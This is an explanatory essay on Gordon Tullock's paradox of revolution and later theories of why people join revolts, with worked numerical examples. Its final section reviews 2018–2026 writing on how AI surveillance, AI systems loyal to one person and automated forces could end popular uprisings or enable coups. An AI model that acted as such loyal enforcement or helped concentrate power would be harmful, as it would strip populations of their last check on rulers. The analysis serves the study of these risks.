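# Tullock's paradox of revolution and the argument that AI surveillance could end popular uprisings

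## Tullock's 1971 argument that joining a revolt does not pay

In *The paradox of revolution* (1971), the economist Gordon Tullock set out a problem in the economic theory of politics. A revolt that replaces a bad government with a better one benefits everyone who lives under it, including those who stayed at home, but those who take part bear the risk of prison, injury or death. One ordinary person's presence barely alters the outcome. Someone who weighs only what they personally stand to gain and lose will therefore stay at home, however much they want the revolt to win, and if everyone reasons this way no revolt takes place. Since 2018, writers on artificial intelligence have extended the argument, suggesting that AI surveillance and automated policing could make taking part so risky that popular uprisings all but cease. But if joining a revolt was already irrational on Tullock's account,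 it is not obvious what AI adds, and the answer depends on the details of his argument.

### Olson and free riding

Tullock worked in public choice, the branch of economics that studies voters, politicians and officials on the assumption that they pursue their own interests, much as buyers and sellers do. He and James Buchanan wrote one of its best-known books, *The Calculus of Consent*, in 1962. As Apolte recounts in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution* (2015), Tullock then turned to dictatorships, whose institutions are clearly not a contract among free individuals. He used the same method, starting from individuals with given preferences and asking what each of them will do.

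Tullock's 1971 article cites only one work, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by his fellow economist Mancur Olson. Olson disputed the common belief that people who share an interest will act together to further it. His argument concerns public goods, which are benefits that nobody can withhold from particular people. For example, a wage rise that a union wins for a whole factory reaches every worker, whether or not they paid their dues. Each worker does best by free riding, which means enjoying the public good while leaving others to provide it. Olson concluded that most unions cannot survive without some form of compulsory membership.

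Olson accepted that people may contribute if they are coerced or offered a separate incentive that only contributors receive. Some members of a small group may also act voluntarily, though they usually do less than would be best for the group. But he held that a large group will otherwise fail to act, even when its members all agree on the goal and how to reach it. Applied to a dictatorship, this means that everyone can detest the ruler, know that everyone else does too, and still do nothing.

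### The calculation, step by step

*Revolutions and rational choice* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2024) traces the earliest formal treatment of revolt to a 1967 paper by Ireland. Tullock later reworked the problem to include private rewards, the benefits that only participants receive.

Take one person who would like the regime gone. Let G be the value to her of a better government, and p the chance that the revolt wins without her. If she does nothing, she can expect

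pG

which is a positive amount, for free. If she joins, the chance of victory rises by some small quantity Δp, and several other things enter the account. She may receive a private reward R if the revolt wins, such as a post in the new government. She suffers a punishment F if it fails. Whoever wins, she runs a risk q of an injury J in the fighting. And she may get some enjoyment or satisfaction E from taking part. Joining is then worth

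(p + Δp)(G + R) − (1 − p − Δp)F − qJ + E

Subtract the value of doing nothing. The large term pG is in both expressions and cancels. Because Δp is tiny, it makes no practical difference to her chances of reward or punishment, and what remains is approximately

ΔpG + pR − (1 − p)F − qJ + E

She joins if this is above zero. Tullock later wrote the public good as Gᵢ, the person's effect on the outcome as Δpᵢ, the reward as Rᵢ, the penalty as pᵢ, the chance of injury as p′, the injury as Jᵢ and the "entertainment value" as Tᵢ. He first worked with an approximation that left out the public good, then put it back and observed that this changed very little unless the person expects to have a major influence on the outcome.

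The value of a decent government counts for little in a person's decision to join a revolt because her joining is unlikely to change who wins. Courtois and colleagues show this with a simplified version of the argument. If the revolt is going to win easily, she gets the better government whether or not she joins. If it is going to lose badly, her joining won't save it. In both cases, joining only leaves her worse off. Her choice affects the outcome only if the two sides are so close that one more person tips the balance, so she has to multiply G, the value to her of the better government, by the probability of that situation.

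One citizen's chance of being decisive is very small in any sizeable country. Shadmehr's *Protest Puzzles* calculates it for a model in which citizens decide simultaneously and each is unsure how burdensome the others find protest. For a citizen who is indifferent between joining and staying at home, the chance is one divided by the number of citizens, or one in a million in a country of a million citizens.

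### A worked example

In Tullock's equation, the regime punishes every participant if the revolt fails, but real regimes miss many of them. The example below therefore adds a detection probability d, the chance that the regime identifies a given participant and can punish them. This term is not in Tullock's article, but the sociologist James Coleman included the risk of punishment as a separate probability in 1990. In the notation used here, Coleman's condition for joining, as Tuncer reports it in *Incentives to Revolt* (2010), is that ΔpG must exceed d(1 − p)F.

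Suppose a better government is worth 100,000 units of currency to a potential rebel, and joining the revolt raises its chance of success by one in a million. Without her, that chance is 20%. If the revolt fails, she has a 5% chance of being detected and given a punishment that costs her 20,000. She expects no private reward and, for simplicity, no injury. Joining then raises her expected benefit from a better government by 100,000 × 0.000001 = 0.1, while her expected punishment is 0.05 × 0.8 × 20,000 = 800. She therefore stays at home if she gets no satisfaction from taking part, but satisfaction worth 1,000 would be enough to make her join.

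Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter:

| Person | Public good (ΔpG) | Expected punishment | Expected reward or enjoyment | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person, E = 0 | 0.1 | −800 | 0 | −799.9 |
| Same person, better government worth 200,000 | 0.2 | −800 | 0 | −799.8 |
| Ordinary person, E = 1,000 | 0.1 | −800 | 1,000 | +200.1 |
| Person who expects a post worth 5,000 if the revolt wins | 0.1 | −800 | 1,000 | +200.1 |
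| Officer who raises the chance of victory by one percentage point | 1,000 | −790 | 0 | +210 |

The officer's expected punishment is slightly lower because that one percentage point also makes defeat less likely.

The third person in the table would join only if the probability of detection were below 6.25%. At higher probabilities, the expected punishment exceeds her 1,000 of satisfaction. Tullock's original equation in effect sets the probability at 100%, which makes the expected punishment 16,000, so she would not join.

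Much therefore depends on E, which Tullock called entertainment and considered a weak motive. In a passage that Apolte quotes, he wrote that people will take some risks "for the fun of it, but not very severe ones", and he thought this explained the student unrest of his own day better than it explained serious revolutions. One can read E more generously, as duty, moral conviction or the wish to have been there. That makes it easier to understand why people join, but if E can take any value, the equation is compatible with any turnout. Shadmehr objects on similar grounds that assuming protest is psychologically rewarding enough to be worthwhile denies the paradox rather than resolving it.

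### What Tullock found paradoxical

Later authors mostly use "paradox of revolution" to mean that Tullock's reasoning implies large societies should never have revolutions, yet they do. Courtois and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off than if they had cooperated.

Tullock accepted that revolutions happen. He was puzzled by the gap between how people describe them and what moves the participants. Historians and editorial writers discuss revolutions as struggles over liberty, poverty or oppression, which are all public goods or the lack of them. Tullock argued that a participant ignores these public goods because they have almost no weight in her decision, while a historian ignores the private payoffs because he will get neither a ministry nor a prison sentence from the revolution. Tullock called these payoffs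 "costs and benefits for other people, not for him", in a passage that Dempster, Ekelund and Thornton quote in *Understanding the timing and outcome of the Russian Revolution* (2023).

On this view, people join a revolution to gain power, wealth or safety for themselves, and any better government that results is a by-product. Revolutionaries still have good reason to talk about freedom, because ideas help persuade others that their interests coincide with the revolutionaries' own. Apolte also infers that most successful overthrows are coups by insiders, who can expect a post and whose support can change the result, even if people later describe these coups as mass uprisings.

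### The case for joining the other side

Doing nothing is not the only alternative to revolt. A person can also fight for the government, and Tullock applied the same reasoning to that choice. Let D be the reward that the government gives its defenders if it survives, and S the cost that victorious rebels impose on them if it does not. Compared with staying neutral, the gain from defending the regime is approximately

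−ΔpG + (1 − p)D − pS − qJ + E

The public good term is now negative, since a defender makes the better government slightly less likely, but it is the same negligible size. Suppose a militia offers our potential rebel a bonus of 2,000 if the regime survives, and the rebels would make her pay 5,000 if they won. If the revolt still has a 20% chance of success and we ignore injury and enjoyment, her expected gain from defending the government is 1,600 − 1,000 = 600, even though its fall would be worth 100,000 to her.

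With these numbers, however, she would rather be neutral than loyal once the revolt's chance of success passes about 29%. Officials and officers may not have that option, because whoever wins can punish a senior figure who stood aside. Tullock concluded in a 1974 book that neutrality is sensible for most of the population but a mistake for most members of the government.

### Misery and revolt

If Tullock is right, misery by itself does not predict revolt. Suffering enters his equation through G, and doubling G in the table changes the net gain by only a tenth of a unit. The political scientist Ted Gurr had argued in 1970 that revolts grow out of deprivation relative to what people expect. The two approaches also differ on repression. On the deprivation view, a more brutal regime brings revolt closer because its subjects have more reason to want it gone. In Tullock's equation, the same brutality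 raises G, but it also raises F, which affects the net gain much more. Dempster and colleagues likewise treat political violence in general as a drawback for rebels.

They also apply the argument to Russia before 1917, where much of their evidence contradicts the usual story of deepening misery. Industry was modernising fast, government debt fell sharply relative to the size of the economy between 1894 and 1913, and income inequality was moderate for the period and declining. The middle class was also growing. In the 1897 census, only 5% of Russians were in trades or professions, but that was nearly seven million people, many of whom had little wealth to lose and could hope for positions in a new state.

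This counts against the idea that revolutions come when conditions are at their worst, but it is weaker support for Tullock in particular. The evidence is narrative because the data for a statistical test are lacking, and the revolution came during a disastrous war that changed nearly everything at once. Tuncer notes that the French Revolution and the fall of the Shah of Iran also followed periods of improvement, but describes a rival explanation that fits those cases equally well, in which improvement raises expectations faster than living standards and the resulting frustration leads to revolt. Apolte criticises Tullock on other points but still regards the absence of a link between deprivation and revolt as Tullock's most robust result.

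### What the argument assumes

Tullock assumes that a potential rebel cares only about herself, and Shadmehr shows how much his argument depends on this assumption. Suppose that she values every other citizen's gain at just 1% of her own. In a country of a million people, each of whom would gain 100,000, the revolt's success is then worth roughly a billion to her, and a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome is worth about 1,000. That exceeds the expected punishment of 800, so she joins even without any private reward or enjoyment. The effect does not fade in a bigger country, because the number of people who benefit grows as fast as her own influence shrinks. One can doubt that many people weigh strangers' interests so consistently when they risk prison, but the argument does not require much altruism.

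The argument also depends on Δp being negligible. For a shopkeeper or a student, this is hard to dispute. The economist David Henderson, who heard Tullock present the paper in 1971, recalls on Econlib that Tullock extended the point to the most visible and influential participants. That seems too strong, because in the example someone who can raise the chance of victory by a little under one percentage point has reason to act for the public good alone, and a garrison commander in the capital might well have that much influence.

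Finally, Tullock's equation assumes that one person's choice does not influence anyone else's, so a person who joins raises p only by her own small contribution. Later threshold theories attack this assumption, and Apolte thinks Tullock underrated its importance for mass protest. In a crowd, each arrival can make the next one safer, both because the revolt looks more likely to win and because the police have more faces to identify. If the chance of victory in the example rises to 50% and the detection probability drops to 1%, the expected punishment falls from 800 to 100, and a person who would have needed a strong taste for protest to join on the first day now needs only a mild one.

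## Why revolts happen anyway: answers since 1974

Tullock's own answer was that crowds seldom bring governments down. In *The Social Dilemma* (1974) and *Autocracy* (1987), he argued that dictators fall mainly to members of their own governments, who, unlike ordinary rebels, have real influence on the result and a prospect of high office. Econlib's *Gordon Tullock* reports his observation that in most revolutions the victors had been senior officials of the government they overthrew.

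### Why insiders can organise

Plotters still face a collective action problem, since each would prefer the others to take the risk. Apolte explains that a small group is more likely to solve it because a few conspirators can share out the ministries among themselves, whereas nobody can credibly promise a post to each of a hundred thousand marchers. A small group can also conspire in secret more easily. Even so, no plotter can be sure of the others' support, and dictators add to the uncertainty by banning any talk of their removal. Tullock's example was a disaffected lieutenant in the dictator's bodyguard who does not realise how many others feel as he does. Once enough officials have committed themselves to the plot, however, the rest change sides quickly, because a new ruler may punish those who stayed loyal to the old one.

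The public may gain little from this. Tullock wrote in *Autocracy*, as quoted by the Future of Freedom Foundation, that the usual successor to a dictator is another dictator with much the same policies.

Tullock thought mass uprisings had almost no chance if the police and army were "reasonably efficient and willing to shoot to kill". In 1987 he thought domestic uprisings were unlikely to topple the communist governments of eastern Europe. Most of those governments fell two years later, with huge crowds in the streets. Apolte allows that Poland might fit Tullock's theory, because Solidarity, an organised trade union with prominent leaders, forced the change there, but he does not think East Germany fits. Private rewards are unlikely to explain the crowds, and Wintrobe (2003), in *Rational Revolutions*, knows of nobody who has proposed that they do.

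### Participation thresholds

The main rival explanation starts from the fact that protest often gets safer as more people join. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the share of others who must already be protesting before that person joins. Thresholds range from 0%, for someone who will start a riot alone, to 100%, for someone who will never take part.

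Tullock's calculation produces such thresholds if the risk of punishment falls as turnout rises. In the earlier example, the rebel had a 4% chance of punishment, counting the risks of both defeat and detection. If punishment means a loss of 20,000 to her and taking part gives her only 200 of satisfaction, her threshold is the turnout at which that chance drops below 1%, and she will wait until the crowd is that large.

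Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have. These thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by a second person with threshold 2, one person breaks a window and nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, so an observer can't infer from what happened that the first was full of radicals and the second full of contented citizens.

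More generally, let A(x) be the share of people with a threshold of x or less. When a share r has joined, a share A(r) will riot at the next step, so the riot stops growing when A(r) = r. The average threshold therefore predicts the riot's size poorly.

Real crowds may be less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome depend less on small differences between groups. For instance, if people with a threshold of 2 sometimes join after seeing only one rioter, the riot can spread even without the missing person.

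### Why revolutions come as a surprise

Granovetter took thresholds as given, but under a dictatorship nobody can observe them in advance. Kuran (1989) built a theory of revolution on this difficulty in *Sparks and prairie fires*. He argued that people who dislike their government hide their real opinion of it for fear of the consequences, a practice called preference falsification.

In Kuran's model, a person choosing which side to support in public weighs the rewards and penalties she will get from other people against the discomfort of misrepresenting her views. The rewards for supporting a side grow with the number of its supporters. Like Tullock, Kuran leaves out the value of a better government. But unlike Tullock's rebels, people in Kuran's model hold back from joining a side they dislike, even when switching would bring them greater rewards. This explains why some Iranians stood by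 the Shah at great risk, even after he fell in 1979.

Kuran considers several cases in which everybody publicly supports the government. In one, a revolution begins only if people come to expect that more than 50% will side with the opposition. In another, where the opposition can offer its supporters more, an expected 20% is enough. The second country is much closer to revolution, but nobody could tell this from its citizens' public behaviour.

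Iran is his main example. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah left the country, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who would replace him, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. As late as that December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a new place of exile for him, because his permission to stay in France was due to expire in April.

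Growing discontent can bring a country closer to revolution without starting one. In another of Kuran's examples, 20% of the population privately want everything the opposition stands for, but none of them will admit it if they expect to be the only ones. He agrees with Tullock that misery is not enough to start a revolution, but in Kuran's theory private opinions do influence what people eventually do.

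A theory like this is hard to test. If private opinions and thresholds stay hidden until people act, researchers can make almost any uprising, or the absence of one, fit the theory afterwards. A proper test needs a separate measure of what people really think.

### Leipzig in 1989

The people of Leipzig had good reason to hide their views. In June 1953, the East German regime violently put down a revolt by 500,000 people, and there were no more mass demonstrations until 1989 (Lohmann 1997, *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*). On 4 September 1989, around 1,200 people gathered at the city's St Nicholas Church (Deutschlandmuseum, *The SED hates Mondays!*). From 25 September, people demonstrated on thirteen Mondays in a row. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell three days later.

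No group organised the crowd of thousands that gathered on 9 October, according to Opp, Voss and Gern's *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (1995), and the authorities did not try to crush it. The protest was more like the growing crowd in Granovetter's square than one of Tullock's coups.

Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, studied 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991 and argued that they brought hidden information about the regime into the open. Besides protecting the next person who joins, a large crowd may show her that many others have had bad experiences of the regime. In Lohmann's theory, turnout has the most influence when it is higher than people expected, and moderates matter more than extremists because people already expect extremists to protest.

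Economists usually use the term more narrowly. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines an information cascade as a situation in which people do best to act the same way whatever their private information. Their actions then reveal nothing new to others. On this definition, the years of outward obedience before 1989 resemble a cascade at least as much as the marches do. Such cascades are fragile because the people in them are often close to indifferent, so a small amount of new information can change their minds.

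It remains unclear why any one person went. Opp, Voss and Gern surveyed a representative sample of 1,300 Leipzig citizens in late 1990, and many said they had believed their own actions were politically influential. The researchers concluded that protesters overestimate their influence. In Tullock's equation, this means protesters act on an inflated Δp, the amount by which one person raises the revolt's chance of success. The rebel in the earlier example, who raised that chance by one in a million, would have to overestimate her influence by a factor of almost 8,000 for the prospect of a better government alone to make her join.

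Lohmann objected that the survey took place a year after the protests had succeeded, when people could easily misremember how influential they had felt. Opp replied that survey answers still reveal more about the protesters than a formal model with unrealistic assumptions.

The model was Lohmann's own, and she used it to show that self-interested people can revolt without any illusions. Suppose ten people would each gain 1 from a successful revolt, which needs at least three participants. Each knows her own cost of joining, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If everyone expects nobody to join, nobody does. But there is also an equilibrium in which everyone with a cost below about 0.28 joins. Someone with exactly that cost has a 28% chance of being the decisive third participant, so her expected gain from joining equals her cost. The revolt then succeeds a little more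 than half the time. This works because there are only ten people. Lohmann concedes that turnouts in the hundreds of thousands are still a challenge for the theory.

### The critical share

Apolte combines Tullock's insiders and the crowds of the threshold theories in one model. His ordinary protesters know that they cannot change the outcome and protest only to express themselves. G now stands for the satisfaction of open dissent and C for the punishment, which the regime can inflict only if it survives. Each person weights C by a factor that rises evenly from 1 for the boldest to 2 for the most cautious.

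Suppose that the regime is certain to survive if nobody dissents, and that its chance of survival is 1 − s\* if people expect a share s\* to do so. The person who is bolder than everyone except a share s of the population has a factor of 1 + s. She joins if

G > (1 − s\*) × C × (1 + s)

The share that actually joins is therefore

s = G / [C(1 − s\*)] − 1

or 0% or 100% if the formula gives a number outside that range. Setting s equal to s\* gives the turnout at which expectations are exactly right:

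critical share = √(1 − G/C)

If the satisfaction of dissent is worth three-quarters of the punishment, G/C is 0.75 and the critical share is 50%. This balance is unstable. The table shows what happens if people first expect turnout just below or just above 50%, and then expect each round's turnout to match the last.

| Expected share at the start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
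|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 47% | 42% | 29% | 5% | 0% |
| 51% | 53% | 60% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

If people expect 49% to join a protest, only 47% find it worthwhile to come. The low turnout makes the regime look safer and punishment more likely, so fewer come each time until the protest dies out. If they expect 51%, more than 51% come, punishment looks less likely, and the protest keeps growing. Heavier punishment raises the turnout people must expect for a protest to grow, and surveillance that made punishment more certain would do the same.

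The model does not explain how expectations rise from 0% to 50%. The gap is so wide because nobody in the model is willing to start a protest alone. With these numbers, even the boldest person waits until she expects more than 25% to join. Events abroad may have helped raise expectations in 1989, when each communist government fell faster than the one before.

Insiders are rewarded only if the ruler falls. With the same values of G and C, this raises the critical share to 69%. But a ministry is worth far more than the satisfaction of marching. If it is worth four times the punishment, the critical share falls to 24%, so the conspirators need only about a quarter of a small circle of officials to join.

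### When commanders change sides

A crowd of any size can fail if soldiers are willing to fire on it, as the Chinese army did around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Apolte therefore adds a second stage, in which a military commander decides whether to stay loyal or join a challenger from within the elite. Joining the challenger is one form of defection, which also includes soldiers, police or officials refusing to obey the ruler.

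Suppose that the commander has a 60% chance of keeping his post if he stays loyal. If he defects, he has an 80% chance if the new leader calms the protesters and a 30% chance if the protests continue. Defection then pays if the challenger's chance of calming them is above

(0.6 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 60%

The protests matter to the commander because an order to suppress them tests his authority. Officers at every rank below him have to pass it on, and some may refuse. He can avoid that risk by backing a new leader who can send the crowd home. If the protesters hate him as much as they hate the ruler, he doesn't have that option, because no challenger is likely to keep him in his post, and he will probably give the order to shoot.

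On this account, Tullock was right that a ruler falls when insiders abandon him, but wrong to think that crowds have no influence on those insiders. Wintrobe also thinks people will join a revolt only once the state looks weak. He argues that more repression may then provoke protest, but is likely to deter it when the state looks strong.

### An experiment in Hong Kong

In threshold models, people are more willing to protest when they expect a larger crowd. Free riding would have the opposite effect, because someone who expects a large crowd can leave the protesting to others. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, tested which effect was stronger among students deciding whether to join Hong Kong's annual pro-democracy march on 1 July 2016.

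A week before the march, the researchers asked students at one university whether they planned to go, and what share of the other participants they thought were planning to. In fact, 17% were. The day before the march, the researchers gave this figure to a random two-thirds of the students and asked all of them to predict actual turnout, paying small amounts for accurate guesses. Two weeks after the march, they asked the students whether they had gone. The analysis covers the 1,234 students who completed all three parts.

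| Student's first guess | Number of students | Effect on the turnout they expected | Effect on their own turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 873 | +4.5 percentage points | −2.1 points |
| Above 17% | 361 | −9.5 points | +6.4 points |

Students were less likely to march if they learned that more of their classmates planned to go than they had guessed, and more likely if they learned that fewer did. The effects are large relative to the 3% of students who marched, but that 3% is only about 37 people. Among the students who had guessed too high, one of the 113 in the control group marched, compared with 18 of the 248 who received the true figure. The fall in turnout among those who had guessed too low is only weakly significant.

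This fits free riding, but Tullock's version does not easily explain it. If one more marcher makes no difference, a student has no more reason to march when the crowd is small. The students may have thought that their presence counted. Cantoni and colleagues also found that more public-spirited students were more likely to march, even among those with similar politics. They offer two other explanations for why students would prefer a smaller march. Students thought that a larger march was more likely to provoke a crackdown, and going to a small one is a stronger sign of commitment.

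The result also means that a growing crowd does not always attract more people. But the march was a poor setting for the mechanisms that Granovetter and Kuran describe. The authorities largely tolerated it, so protesters had less need for safety in numbers, and the students were not hiding their opposition. When asked directly, 92% expressed an unfavourable view of the Chinese Communist Party, and a method that concealed individual answers produced nearly the same figure. Some students did hide their support for political violence, which 22% admitted to directly and an estimated 39% held. Cantoni and colleagues expect that larger crowds may draw people in when a single protest will decide whether a dictator falls or the movement is defeated.

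Protesting once may also lead people to protest again. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2019) used indirect incentives to bring randomly chosen Hong Kong students to a protest. Those who went because of the incentives were more likely to attend another protest a year later, although their political beliefs had not changed.

### The revolution constraint

Courtois and colleagues reviewed fifty years of attempts to explain why individuals join revolutions and found none entirely satisfactory. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson largely avoid the question by treating the population as a single actor that can threaten to revolt. Their models contain a revolution constraint, the minimum that rulers must give the population to keep it from revolting. If ordinary people could expect an income of 60 each after a revolution, allowing for the damage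 it would do, rulers who want to stay in power must leave them at least 60. Acemoglu and Robinson use this threat to explain why wealthy elites gave the vote to the poor.

Apolte objects that Acemoglu and Robinson ignore the collective action problem in their papers of 2000 and 2001 and define it away in their 2006 book. In the example, people might stay at home even if the rulers left them only 20, because no single person could bring about the revolution that would raise their income to 60. Courtois and colleagues agree that the approach sets the paradox aside, but they think this is what makes it original.

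The objection does not show that rulers can ignore the population. If Kuran is right, rulers cannot tell how close a revolution is and may make concessions as a precaution. But neither his theory nor Apolte's yields a particular income below which people revolt. In Apolte's view, a dictator has to satisfy only the few people who could remove him. The dispute affects how much a ruler would gain by making popular revolt impossible. If ordinary people receive a share of the country's income because rulers fear revolt, they could lose that share once revolt became impossible, even if they had never tried to revolt.

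## How the argument was applied to AI, 2018 to 2026

By 2018, many authoritarian governments could collect data on most of their citizens but could not afford to make good use of it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published that year, predicted that AI would cut the cost. Software could pick out the few video clips that a human officer needed to see, or map a dissident group's contacts to find its likely leaders. The paper also said that robots might help a well-funded group control an unwilling population.

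This was mainly an argument about the cost of policing. In January 2025, two papers went further and argued that AI could remove most or all of the threat of revolt. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states and economies serve people's interests largely because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation, and that AI could gradually end this need. It describes revolution as the population's last resort. A state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it put pressure on the government, and if machines replaced police and soldiers, the state would no longer depend on people who could refuse orders.

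*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a worst case in which elites lose their reasons to support democracy. European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent unrest, which threatened their safety and their factories. Elites with AI would lose less from a strike because they would no longer need the workers, and they could suppress dissent with surveillance and later with robots.

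Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) considered the ruler's own staff rather than the crowd. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, but AI systems loyal to one person could do those jobs and replace anyone who went on strike. The argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) likewise expect that automated forces could end dictators' dependence on supporters who can now abandon them.

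Tullock's name seldom appears in this literature. *Political survival in autocracies in the AI era*, by Félix, Duarte and colleagues, combines his work on collective action with research on what dictators can and cannot know. They presented it at a conference in Virginia in October 2024, but their abstract only announces a framework and gives no results. Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, also uses Tullock's 1971 article, in a model of why capitalism survives its crises, but focuses on personalised media rather than surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues make their case without Tullock, and Carvalho relies on Acemoglu and Robinson.

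### Why the paradox is not enough

Surveillance cannot deter people who were never going to join a revolt, so Tullock's paradox supports the AI argument less than it seems to, even though surveillance would make joining a worse choice. In the earlier example, an ordinary person who gets no satisfaction from taking part loses 799.9 by joining when the detection probability is 5%. If AI raises that probability to 90%, her expected punishment rises from 800 to 0.9 × 0.8 × 20,000 = 14,400. Her loss from joining rises to 14,399.9, but she stays at home in both cases.

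If everyone acted on Tullock's calculation, there would be no revolts for AI to prevent. AI can make a difference only by affecting the exceptions to that calculation, such as people who want to take part for its own sake, officers with real influence, crowds that make their members safer, and soldiers who change sides. Anyone who argues that AI will end popular uprisings has to show that it removes these exceptions.

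Carvalho partly avoids this difficulty, because Acemoglu and Robinson treat the population as a single actor. In the earlier example of the revolution constraint, rulers had to leave people an income of 60 because people could expect that much after a revolution. If AI cut the revolution's chance of success to 10%, and failure left people with nothing, their expected income from revolting would be only 6, and rulers could leave them as little as that. But this assumes that the population can act together, which Tullock disputed.

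### A higher chance of being caught

The person who valued taking part at 1,000 was one of the exceptions, since she gained about 200 by joining. With a 90% chance of detection, she would lose about 13,400, so she stays home too. The table shows how strong each of the other motives would have to be to make someone join on its own. The last row assumes a country of a million people.

| Motive | Needed at 5% detection | Needed at 90% detection |
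|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction from taking part | 800 | 14,400 |
| Value of a post if the revolt wins | 4,000 | 72,000 |
| Amount by which one person raises the chance of victory | 0.8 percentage points | 12.2 percentage points |
| Weight on each other citizen's gain, relative to one's own | 0.8% | 14.4% |

Better surveillance therefore weakens all of these exceptions. The public good alone would no longer be enough reason to act for the officer who raised the chance of victory by one percentage point. It would still be enough for a garrison commander who could raise the chance by 20 points, because his expected benefit of 20,000 exceeds an expected punishment of 10,800.

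Surveillance also has limits. Even if the regime caught every participant, the expected punishment in the example would be 16,000, and anyone who valued taking part more than that would still join. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model of people who want to express dissent without being punished for it. More surveillance leads more of them to censor themselves, but if the authority punishes all dissent equally, those with the strongest desire to dissent defy it. If the punishment instead grows with the offence, moderates express themselves freely and extremists hold back.

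A revolt needs more than a few defiant people, and those who follow them rely on safety in numbers. In the earlier example, a growing crowd cut the expected punishment from 800 to 100. If cameras can identify 90% of a crowd of any size, the expected punishment is still 9,000 when the chance of victory reaches 50%. The person whose satisfaction was worth 1,000 would then wait until she was more than 94% sure of victory. This may be the largest effect of surveillance on ordinary protesters, but it depends on the regime being able to punish everyone it identifies.

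Apolte's model shows what heavier punishment does to a whole crowd. With the original numbers, a protest grew by itself if people expected more than 50% to join. If the punishment C doubles, G/C falls from 0.75 to 0.375 and the critical share becomes

√(1 − 0.375) ≈ 79%

Suppose people expect a turnout of 60%. With the original punishment, about 88% would find it worthwhile to come, and everyone would come the next time. With the doubled punishment, nobody would come.

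Doubling the chance of catching each protester has the same effect as doubling the punishment. Raising that chance from 5% to 90%, an eighteenfold increase, would push the critical share to about 98%. The share always stays below 100% because Apolte's example assumes that a regime is certain to fall if everyone openly opposes it.

### Hiding how many others would join

A government that can predict who will protest may not need to threaten everyone. In Granovetter's square, one person with a threshold of 0 sets off a riot of 100. If the police knew everyone's threshold, they could prevent the riot by detaining that person. Finding her is harder than finding the leaders of a known group, because she may have no followers until the day she acts. The randomness that Macy and Evtushenko studied would also make the method less reliable, since someone else might start the riot.

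AI might also reveal the opinions that people hide through preference falsification. If it could infer those opinions from private messages, a ruler would learn how close a revolution was while citizens still overestimated each other's loyalty. He could then make concessions only when he had to, rather than as a precaution.

Censorship keeps citizens from learning how many others share their views. Ova argues that personalised media can do this without a censor, because people who see different feeds do not know what the others have seen. In Ova's model, a revolt succeeds if at least a share θ of the population joins. Joining lowers a person's payoff by t, but those who join receive 1 if the regime falls. When θ is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does, any regime with θ between 0 and 1 can fall if people expect each other to join. When each person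 instead has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of θ, the regime falls only if θ is below 1 − t.

Ova concludes that people will then revolt only in extreme conditions, but the formula supports this only if joining is costly. At t = 0.5, a regime still falls if less than half the population is enough to topple it, but at t = 0.9, it falls only if less than a tenth is enough. Since surveillance raises the cost of joining, isolating citizens from each other would damage a revolt much more when combined with surveillance than it would by itself.

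Ova also concedes that the effect could go in either direction. In models where people can revolt more than once, they learn from failed revolts, and new waves of protest can follow. Feeds also make individual acts of protest more visible, even though they hide how many people have seen each one. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Molly Roberts told Truex that people had used social media both to organise and to repress, and that she expected AI to be similar.

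### Soldiers who cannot refuse

Surveillance and censorship make a revolt harder to start, while automated enforcement makes it harder to win. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways human soldiers and police restrain a government. The government cannot treat them, or the part of the population they come from, too badly, because they could overthrow it or let others do so. They can also refuse particular orders. Replacing them with machines that always obeyed would remove both restraints.

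A small change to Apolte's example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that automated forces give the regime a 50% chance of survival even if everyone protests, that this chance falls evenly from 100% to 50% as expected turnout rises, and that the punishment is unchanged. If people expect everyone to turn out, only half of them find it worthwhile. If they then expect half to turn out, nobody does. There is no longer a critical share, so even the largest protest dies out. In the original example, heavier punishment could not eliminate the critical share.

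On Tullock's theory, loyal machines would matter more than surveillance of citizens, because he thought insiders were the real danger to a dictator. Heavier punishment is a weaker defence against them. In the earlier example of insiders who value a ministry at four times the punishment, doubling the punishment raises the critical share only from 24% to 41%. Automation instead reduces the number of insiders the ruler needs. Forethought points out that after a coup, the new ruler could replace even the people who helped carry it out.

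Officers may foresee that machines will replace them. The commander in the earlier example had a 60% chance of keeping his post if he stayed loyal. If automated forces make the ruler secure enough to raise that chance to 90%, no challenger can win him over. But if he expects machines to replace him, so that loyalty gives him only a 30% chance, he does better to join a challenger with any chance of calming the protesters. A ruler who automates the army could therefore provoke a coup while the army still depends on human officers.

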